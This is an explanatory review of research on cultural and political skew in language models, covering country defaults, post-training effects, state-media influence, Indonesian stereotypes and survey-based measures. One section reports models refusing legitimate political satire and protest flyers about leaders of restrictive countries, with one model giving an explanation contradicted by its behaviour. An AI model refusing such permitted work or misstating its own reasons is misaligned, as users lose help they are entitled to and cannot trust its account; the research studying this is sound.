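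None of the four kinds is the same as a stereotype or an error. Cross-culture generalization can misrepresent people, as when the model puts a Korean neighbor in a kimono. The cause may be that many pages mentioning kimonos together with Japan and South Korea are about "Asian" fashion, art and weddings. But serving biryani to a Pakistani neighbor also counts as cross-culture generalization, because the model memorized the dish for India, and people in Pakistan eat plenty of biryani. Li and colleagues call diffuse answers uninformative and undesirable, yet a woman in Accra may well be wearing jeans, and she might prefer that answer to one that dresses her in festival cloth. The prompt gives the model only a nationality to guess from, so the answer can hardly avoid being either bland or stereotyped.

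A model that gives a bland answer may still have learned something more specific. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could identify the country a cultural statement came from using only the internal activity of the model Gemma-2-9B. The classifier scored 53 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing among 22 classes. Some of what a model has learned about smaller cultures may therefore be missing from its answers because it produces more common items instead.

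### Which country does a model choose when nobody names one?

Most people don't state their nationality when they ask a question, which can leave the model to choose a country. If it always chose the one most represented in its corpus, it would choose the United States or another English-speaking country. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, reported roughly this pattern in the GPT models of the time. Users who asked about holidays or songs in languages other than English often got answers from English-speaking culture, which the researchers attributed to the mostly English training data.

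*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports a larger test. It used 20 questions on each of 66 subjects, from etiquette to trade, in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 questions. Each question left the place open, as in "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?" Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered every question, and another model listed the countries in each answer.

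On average, about two thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. When asked in German, for example, the models mostly wrote about Germany. Among other countries, the most frequently mentioned was Japan for five of the eight models and the United States for two, with one tie. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times in 10,560 answers.

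The paper's counts show that "All" in its title is an overstatement. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the models mentioned Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times. Each country was mentioned more often in 11 of the languages. Japan led in most of the widely spoken ones, such as Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, while the United States led in languages including Korean, Persian, Swahili and Amharic.

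Models also seem to mention a wider range of places when they answer in languages with more text. In English, the models mentioned 157 different countries and regions on average, compared with 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, this number rose with the language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). Fernandez de Landa and colleagues see the amount of training data as a likely reason. Another is where each language is spoken. Most Amharic speakers live in Ethiopia, so answering them about Ethiopia may simply be a good guess, whereas a question in English could come from almost anywhere.

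Newer studies that ask different kinds of question still find a lean towards English-speaking countries. *DiSCo* (2026) had six tuned models choose among options from 12 cultures with no information about the user. The models picked the British option 18 percent of the time and the American one 17 percent, each about twice what an even spread would give. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, 33 percent of the responses to prompts that named no culture were closest to the United States and 27 percent to the United Kingdom. The lean is weaker for judgements of behaviour. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had four models rate how appropriate behaviour was in 150 everyday situations, and compared the ratings with surveys from 90 societies. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest to the models'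 ratings, depending on the model.

These results need not conflict, because the tasks differ. In the Japan study, the task calls for a place that can serve as an example of culture, while the other studies test what a model treats as normal when culture isn't the subject. An American writer who needs an example of a tea ritual might well think of Kyoto, since people seldom think of their own habits as "culture". If much of the corpus is written from that point of view, a model could learn from it both to choose Japan as its example and to treat American habits as the norm. No one has tested this explanation, and it would not obviously account for Japan's lead in Chinese. The results do rule out the claim that models always default to the West.

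### What post-training does to the skew

Post-training could correct the skew from pretraining, leave it unchanged or add a new one. In an early comparison, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, some only pretrained and others after one or more steps of post-training.

One test used transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints and a partner guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from their conversation. Before post-training, the models did about equally badly with all three varieties, getting 5 to 8 percent right. Training on example answers helped with every variety, but not equally. One version of Mistral gained 29 percentage points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian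 ones. A gap of about one point between varieties grew to as much as 17.

Tuning also changed which countries' opinions the models' answers resembled. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while its chat version's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the tuned models moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil.

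Post-training did not override every preference from pretraining. The developers of Starling, one of the chatbots, trained it with a reward model, a program that scores answers so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. When Ryan and colleagues had the reward model score statements that praised or criticised various countries, its ranking of the countries closely matched Americans' favourites in Gallup polls. But Starling's own preferences stayed close to those of the pretrained Mistral model it was built on. The researchers suggest that the post-training prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries, so the rewards had little effect on these preferences. If so, a skew from pretraining can survive wherever the post-training data has no relevant examples.

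Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for the stage at which the preference for Japan appears. They put the 1,320 English questions to eight pretrained models and their tuned versions. The tuned versions mentioned more countries on average, 149 instead of 116, but spread their mentions less evenly. The measure of evenness was normalized entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

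Here *N* is the number of countries mentioned and *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that country *i* receives. The value is 1 if every country gets an equal share, and it approaches 0 if one country gets nearly all of them. For Mistral-7B, evenness fell from 0.81 to 0.63 even though the number of countries mentioned rose from 91 to 160. That is like going from an equal split among about 39 countries to one among about 24. Evenness fell in seven of the eight models and rose very slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

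After tuning, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. The researchers conclude that tuning sharply increases references to both countries, but their counts support this only for Japan. The average count for the United States did rise, from 299 to 343, but the pretrained models had left many more questions without a usable answer. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26 and mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

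Tuning also did not remove the differences between developers, as the researchers suggest. China's count rose in all three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and fell in the five American and French models. In the smallest Qwen model, it rose from 32 to 310, about level with Japan and the United States.

The Allen Institute for AI also publishes versions of its models from partway through post-training, so readers can see when the change happens. The figures below are mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the counts in the Japan study.

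| Model | Japan: after pretraining | Japan: after example answers | Japan: final | US: after pretraining | US: after example answers | US: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | 5 | 28 | 17 | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 5 | 32 | 37 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 5 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 26 |

Most of the change happens when a model is trained on example answers, and the later steps mostly preserve it. The direction varies by model. The smaller OLMo 2 model shifted strongly towards the United States, while the Olmo 3 models shifted towards Japan and, at first, away from the United States. If tuning itself pushed models towards one country, models from the same institute would presumably shift towards the same one, so the particular example answers seem a more likely cause.

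Some of the contrast may come from the test itself. Before testing the pretrained models, the researchers showed them sample questions and answers, including two answers that began "I'll choose" followed by the name of a country. They discarded any reply that repeated a country from the samples. The pretrained Olmo 3 model gave no usable answer to 46 percent of the questions, and nobody knows which countries it would have named. When the researchers gave tuned OLMo models the same samples, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt is less likely to explain the whole difference. This part of the study covered only English.

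No one has yet explained why example answers would favour Japan. One possibility is that a small number of cultural examples may have a large influence, since Sahu and colleagues found that only about 12 percent of Olmo 3's example prompts are cultural. The Allen Institute publishes the data, so someone could count how many of the cultural examples mention Japan.

Google researchers and their colleagues compared pretrained and tuned models more evenly, using factual questions. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and asked them in 12 languages without naming a place. Their measure of American bias, taken over the 11 languages other than English, is

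$$B_{US}=P_{\text{observed}}-P_{\text{expected}}$$

The observed term is how often a model's response includes the American answer. The expected term is how often that answer is right for countries that use the language, since some of them share an emergency number or a drinking age with the United States. Across 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of responses, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average bias was 0.24. Models replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5 percent of responses. In 17.5 percent, they gave the right local answer and added the American one.

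To isolate the effect of post-training, Mor-Lan and colleagues showed pretrained and tuned models the same three sample questions, which were on topics like arithmetic and favoured no country. In every model family, the tuned versions included the American answer more often. They also tended to treat more equally the countries that share a language. Before tuning, a model asked in Spanish was more likely to favour a few countries over others like Honduras and Bolivia.

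Both changes seem to come from tuned models listing more answers, perhaps because their training rewards thoroughness. A longer list has room for smaller countries as well as for the United States. The increase in the number of answers was strongly correlated with the increase in American bias (0.95). The link with fairer treatment of countries that share a language was weaker and could be due to chance.

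Part of the increase in measured bias therefore comes from longer answers, because the measure counts an American answer anywhere in the list. Length doesn't explain why a list written for someone asking in Korean includes the United States. One model, asked in Korean for the international phone code, gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. A user in Seoul can find the right code in that reply. A French speaker who asked another model when "the constitution" was signed was much worse off, because the model gave the date of the American one.

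## Does changing the training data change what a model says?

The studies in the previous section mostly looked for matches between a corpus and a model's answers, but such matches can have other causes. Researchers get firmer evidence by adding text to a model's training and seeing whether its answers change, or by tracing recognisable text from its author to the model. Chinese state media suit both methods because the government supplies newspapers with some pre-written articles, whose wording is distinctive enough to find elsewhere.

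Waight, Yang and colleagues combine six studies of this kind in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains the results together better than any other explanation. The strength of that argument depends on which alternatives each study rules out.

### Official wording in the corpus

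The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, the web corpus that Sahu and colleagues sampled, using a standard measure of copied text:

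$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the number of times a five-word run, *k*, occurs in the web document and the state article, respectively. A document counted as a match if the similarity was at least 0.2. For two texts of equal length with no repeated runs, a similarity of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their five-word runs. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 percent of them and the other in 95 percent.

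About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent, while for football and the weather it was close to the overall rate. The measure is therefore unlikely to be simply picking up phrases common to all Chinese writing.

But few of the matches are reprints of whole articles, and only 12 percent came from a known government or news site. Waight and colleagues think most matches result from official wording spreading across the Chinese internet. A forum post or a local authority's notice can therefore count as a match if it repeats enough standard phrases.

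Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares documents containing official wording with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12. This is a fairer comparison, and the ratio is still large.

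Waight and colleagues tested for memorization to find out whether ChatGPT and Claude, whose training data is secret, had learned from similar text. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorized if the number of character edits needed to correct it was less than 40 percent of the length of the longer text, so a 20-character ending could have up to seven wrong characters.

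Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases. They completed these at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, many of which were notices that a site does not endorse the articles it reprints. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were also harder to predict, so the models were probably not just guessing.

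A model could still have learned a slogan from a page that quoted it, perhaps critically. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted articles, which is harder to explain by scattered quotations. But a model can reproduce a slogan without agreeing with it, so these results do not show that the training data affected its opinions.

### Adding the text to a model

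The third study is the only one of the six that changes the training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news, chosen to match the scripted articles in subject, year and length;
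- general web text from CulturaX of similar length, without the state-coordinated documents.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents of extra pretraining, up to 64,000, and then tuned every copy on the same English example answers. The baseline was a Llama 2 model that received the same tuning but no extra pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with the baseline's on 144 prompts about China and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

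After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two training sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model and the model trained on 64,000 pages of general web text both answered that it is. The model trained on ordinary state news answered that it is not and described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

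The web text controls for the effect of extra training on Chinese in general. The unscripted news controls for subject, since it covers similar matters to the scripted news. The remaining difference must come from how the scripted articles are written, or from some other feature that the matching missed. This difference is probably smaller than the full effect of state control, because the government also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

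The web text also made answers more favourable, even though the researchers had removed the documents they could trace to the state. Their search may have missed some official wording. Chinese authors may also write more favourably about their government for other reasons, including national pride and fear of punishment. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Its results also do not show how strongly the same articles would affect a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the articles near the end of its training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The original corpus also contained little Chinese text to offset the 6,400 articles. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of adjusting the whole model. Their reported uncertainty covers differences between prompts but not between repeated training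 runs.

They repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. So the direction of the effect seems reliable for small models, but its size in large models is unknown.

The effect also depended partly on language. Training on scripted articles in simplified Chinese changed the model's answers most in Chinese, then in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, but it also changed the answers in English. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should therefore be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

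### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction by putting political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject, without knowing which language each had originally been written in. All nine were fluent in Chinese and had either grown up in China or studied its politics. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time.

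On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the model is just more polite about every government in Chinese. The average hides some variation, though, because the assistants tended to agree with one another on individual questions, favouring the Chinese version on some and the English version on others.

The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of 828 prompts about six countries. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States. A statistical correction using human judgements barely changed the results.

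The differences are often in emphasis. In one example reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

These comparisons show which answer is more favourable, not which is more accurate. English text has its own slant, and the gap would look the same if the English answers were too harsh. The gap might also have causes other than state media. Developers' post-training might differ between languages, or the model might infer the reader's beliefs from a question in Chinese and adjust its answer to suit. The Llama 2 experiment shows that state media can produce such a gap, but not how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media.

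In the fifth study, the researchers checked whether their own questions, such as whether a leader is a dictator, had created the effect. They took 822 messages about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese versions again received more favourable answers from every model. Half of a sample of political messages in WildChat asked for help producing school essays or work documents, so slanted text could reach readers who never used the chatbot and don't know it wrote what they are reading.

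### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, because most text in such a language comes from one media system. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score in the World Press Freedom Index.

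In countries with a less free press, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between the two languages, while the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it does not come from the models being more positive in general in Turkmen or Vietnamese. It mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison, and when they used other measures of media freedom.

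The study shows only a correlation. Countries with an unfree press differ in many other ways, including how much anyone writes in their language. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have little text online, and state outlets supply a sizeable share of the pages in several such languages. A government with modest influence over its newspapers might then have a large influence on a model because few other people publish. Waight and colleagues predict the strongest effects where an institution publishes a great deal in consistent wording, in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad.

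A government can affect chatbots this way without having them in mind. In their article for Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that past governments deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect attempts in future.

### The same tests on newer models

The paper's models were out of date after almost a year and a half in review, so the team repeated the main tests on models available in 2026 and published the results on a website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. A panel of six language models judged that all nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

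The gap between languages was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable in 59 percent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. The *Cross-Model Audit* page therefore compares models with each other in the same language as well. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength *s* such that

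$$P(i\text{ is judged more favourable than }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so it would win about 98% of comparisons with an average competitor. English training data can hardly explain why one company's model differs so much from the rest in English. The company's data selection or post-training seems a more likely cause, so a comparison between languages can miss a slant that a developer applies to all of them.

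The result for press freedom also held in newer models and with China added to the list. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much models' answers in its own language favour its government. That correlation is very strong, but it measures how consistently the two move together, not how far a model's answers shift.

The original study sent refusals to the judges, who usually preferred the other answer. This replication instead drops every question that a model refused in either language. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page, this removed 2.5 percent of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, dropping them could make the gap between languages look smaller or larger than it is.

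Newer models also complete far more of the official phrases from memory. Larger models generally memorize more, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. As *Memorization Evidence* explains, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment, but reused the older models' responses, which they had collected without that instruction. They also began searching the whole reply for the missing words instead of only its opening, but this is less of a concern because they did so for old and new models alike.

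### Indonesian stereotypes and the choice of sources

State media are an unusual kind of text because they are written to persuade. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary sources also affect what a model says. They pretrained a small model on six mixes of text over 500,000 training steps, varying the sources and adding local languages such as Javanese and Sundanese to the Indonesian. The text was part of the mix throughout training, which avoids the main weakness of the Llama 2 experiment, where the articles were added last.

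To measure stereotypes, the team wrote 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences that differ only in a word or phrase. In one pair, the first sentence describes Sundanese people as friendly in daily life and the other describes them as stiff. Five native speakers checked whether each pair reflected a stereotype they recognised, and the team kept the pairs that at least three accepted. They then translated the pairs into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, and a native speaker of each language corrected the translations.

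The test calculates the perplexity of each sentence instead of asking the model questions. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. It is *e* raised to the power of the average −log *p* over the sentence's tokens, and that average is the penalty that pretraining reduces. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the lower perplexity, so a model with no bias either way should score about 50%.

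For Indonesian, training on Common Crawl text produced more bias than training on Wikipedia and news articles, which people had edited. This complicates the earlier criticism of quality filters. A filter that selects pages resembling Wikipedia drops some groups' writing, but it may also drop some of the web's casual generalisations about those groups. Developers who want a model to draw on more groups' writing and repeat fewer stereotypes may have to choose the additional text carefully.

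Hanif and colleagues also found that adding local languages generally increased bias, possibly because a model has to learn a language before it can learn the stereotypes expressed in it. Their scores for existing models fit this explanation. On pairs about identity and demographics, Llama 2 7B scored 56 in Indonesian, while Sailor2 8B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 77. In Makasar, which has far fewer speakers, they scored 46 and 47. The Makasar scores probably reflect how little Makasar either model has learned rather than a lack of bias.

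The scores are also imprecise. The category for ideology and religion has only 49 pairs, so chance could easily move a score by seven points. If "friendly" is more common than "stiff" in one source, a model trained on it may also prefer the friendly sentence whatever group it describes. The experiment gives good reason to think the source of the text matters, but it doesn't identify which feature of Common Crawl is responsible.

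### Refusing to criticise leaders

Some political differences in models' behaviour may come more from company policy than from training data. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines one such difference, how readily models criticise leaders. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. Nic Suzor, a Board member, led the research with two of the Board's staff, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver.

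In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. They picked five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they chose four targets, such as the leader or the government in general. They wrote seven requests about each target and sent each request to every model five times. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

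Two of the seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. On average, the models refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. A bland or flattering flyer also counted as a refusal. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
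|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The models' explanations are not reliable evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to produce a flyer against Turkey's president, and its explanation was that it makes no such material about any political figure in any country. But it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time.

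A model may also refuse to criticise a government without favouring it. The Board's researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models refused equally often for places with permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of 232 answers against protesting in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk in the answer or in the reasoning before it. Llama 4 Maverick advised against both supporting these governments and protesting, which sounds more like caution about the user's safety than admiration for the rulers.

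This design cannot separate the effect of data from that of company policy, because the researchers saw only the models' outputs and both would produce the same refusals. The Board states that it can't determine the cause. A model might have learned from its corpus that people writing about Thailand's king avoid criticizing him. Or its developer might have trained it to avoid legal trouble or danger to users, and the model might have applied that training most strongly where the law is harshest.

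There are some clues in favour of post-training. Google's two models presumably learned from much of the same web, yet one refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive places and the other none. Taiwan is another clue, because its laws protect criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places, so the model seems to respond to something broader than local law, perhaps the political sensitivity of the subject. (The Board's table on Taiwan appears to swap the rows for Google's and DeepSeek's models. It lists refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text.)

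A better test would compare the pretrained and tuned versions of the same model, as Mor-Lan and colleagues did for emergency numbers and constitutions. Meta and DeepSeek release the weights of some of their models, so outsiders could run this test on political text. If a pretrained model continued a flyer against the Thai king as often as one against Donald Trump, but its tuned version refused only the flyer against the king, the refusals would have to come from post-training.

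## How is cultural skew in a model's answers measured, and can the measures be trusted?

To show that a model leans towards one culture, researchers have to compare its output with a human baseline. Most use national surveys of values, an approach that has also drawn the most criticism. Others test which names and dishes a model treats as likely in a sentence, or compare its descriptions of a country with what people there say is important.

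### Distance from a country's answers

Suppose a survey asks how important religion is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The table shows the percentage of people in an invented country who choose each answer, and how often two invented models do.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 |

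A comparison of averages makes model B look perfect, although it gives only the two rarest answers. The Wasserstein distance avoids this mistake by measuring how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one row into the other. On a five-point scale it is

$$W=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|F(k)-G(k)|$$

Here *F(k)* is the country's running share, meaning the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *G(k)* is the model's. Dividing by 4, the largest possible total of the gaps between them, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The country's running shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and model A's are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The gaps add up to 1.2, so the distance is 0.3. Model B's running share is 0.5 at every step, and its gaps also add up to 1.2, so by this measure the two models are equally far from the country.

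Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers fit the countries the models come from. They told three open-weight models to answer one World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a ten-point scale. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, defined by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the survey round.

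| Model | Distance from China | Distance from Slovakia | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model fitted its home country best, and the Chinese model fitted China worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute part of this to how the answers were distributed. About half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, and a model that keeps giving the same answer can match that single peak more easily than the wide spread of American answers.

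That explanation works only if the model's usual answer is near the peak. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but this can't be right for the Chinese ones. A Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between the two distributions' averages, and the Chinese average is 2.8, so a constant 7 would score about 0.47 rather than 0.20. Qwen's 0.44 is roughly what answers around 7 would produce. The finding about Qwen therefore looks sound, at least for this one question about religion, but the reason for Gemma's result is unclear.

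Personas test how well a model imitates people from a country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, also looked at how models answer when nobody names a country. They used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores populations on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They gave the survey to eight models, 50 times each, and added up the gaps between each model's six scores and those of six countries.

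Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest, with a total gap of 52 points, even though its developer is Chinese. Both DeepSeek models differed from China by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries.

These totals depend on very few answers. Hofstede's formula for individualism, for example, is

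$$35(m_4-m_1)+35(m_9-m_6)+C$$

where each *m* is the average answer to one question and *C* is a constant. If a model's average answer to a single question changes by one point, its score changes by 35, which is two thirds of DeepSeek V3.1's total distance from the United States. Luther and Brown report that the differences within a dimension came largely from one or two questions. They conclude that the models' leanings reflect their training data, but they didn't examine any training data. With only six countries in the comparison, a model "closest to the United States" might also be closer still to Canada or Denmark.

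### What an average hides

Hofstede's scores are national averages, and very few people may actually give the average answer. When Americans answered the question about God, 39 percent chose 10 and a smaller group clustered at 1, so the average was 6.7. A model that always answered 7 would nearly match that average, but most Americans chose a different number. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 percent chose 10, but Bielik chose 5 nine times out of ten when it answered for them.

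A model could match the spread of people's answers to every question and still combine answers in ways that people don't. In the survey data, someone who wants a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, across people in each country and across repeated runs of each model, and then measured the distance between the resulting tables of correlations. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries. A small Mistral model had average answers very close to the American ones, but its distance from the American correlations was 1.62, and its answers were correlated with each other far more strongly than people's are.

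This test treats each run of a model as one respondent, which is debatable. It still gives a good reason not to substitute a model for a survey sample just because their averages match.

### Local and Western names, dishes and drinks

The second approach doesn't ask for opinions. For *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) collected 19,530 names, foods, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs in nine Asian languages, and native speakers sorted them into local and Western. The researchers also took sentences from social media and replaced the item in each with a gap. One Korean sentence means roughly "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ___", and its verb shows that the missing item is a drink.

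The score is the percentage of pairs, each made of one Western and one local item, in which the model gives the Western item a higher probability of filling the gap. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- makgeolli (Korean rice wine), 0.020;
- sikhye (a sweet Korean rice drink), 0.004;
- espresso, 0.010;
- root beer, 0.001.

Espresso beats sikhye in one of the four pairs, and the Korean drink wins the other three, so the score is 25 percent. A model that ignored culture would score about 50 percent, and one that interpreted the sentence correctly should score close to zero.

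Four models from different developers mostly scored between 30 and 40 percent on sentences that only a local item could fit. They favoured local items overall, but much less reliably than a Korean speaker would. Scores were only slightly higher on sentences that would suit an item from any culture, so the clues in the sentence made little difference. Part of the error may come from the method, which multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens. A name that the model splits into more tokens therefore tends to get a lower probability, whatever its culture.

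The result also depends on the task, and a model that favors Western items when filling a gap in a text can still do better with local ones when finding items in a paragraph. When Naous and colleagues had the models find a name or dish mentioned in a paragraph, most did better with local items than with Western ones, although Llama and Qwen did better with Western items in Vietnamese and Urdu.

### What people say matters in their own culture

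A model might name many Korean drinks and still describe Korea in terms of things that Koreans consider unimportant. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Cultural Authenticity*, using an earlier survey in which people in nine countries described in their own words what they considered most important in their culture. A language model sorted the survey answers into categories such as food, customs and architecture. The percentages below are from four of the countries.

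| Category | France | India | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and places | 36 | 48 | 56 | 53 |
| Customs | 10 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Food | 14 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Religious rituals | 4 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Communication | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The survey question mentioned "cultural artifacts" first, which may have led people to think of temples and monuments. So the figures are probably more reliable for comparing countries than for measuring how much people care about buildings.

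The researchers then collected 425 replies about each country from each of three models and counted how often each category appeared. One of their measures of fit was cosine similarity, the formula that Waight and colleagues used to find copied text, where 1 means the proportions match exactly. A model can score high on this measure and still rank the categories differently from people. Suppose people divide their answers 50, 30 and 20 between buildings, customs and food, while model A divides its mentions 40, 30 and 30, and model B 30, 30 and 40. Model A scores 0.97, and model B still scores 0.89 even though it mentions food most often, the category people mention least.

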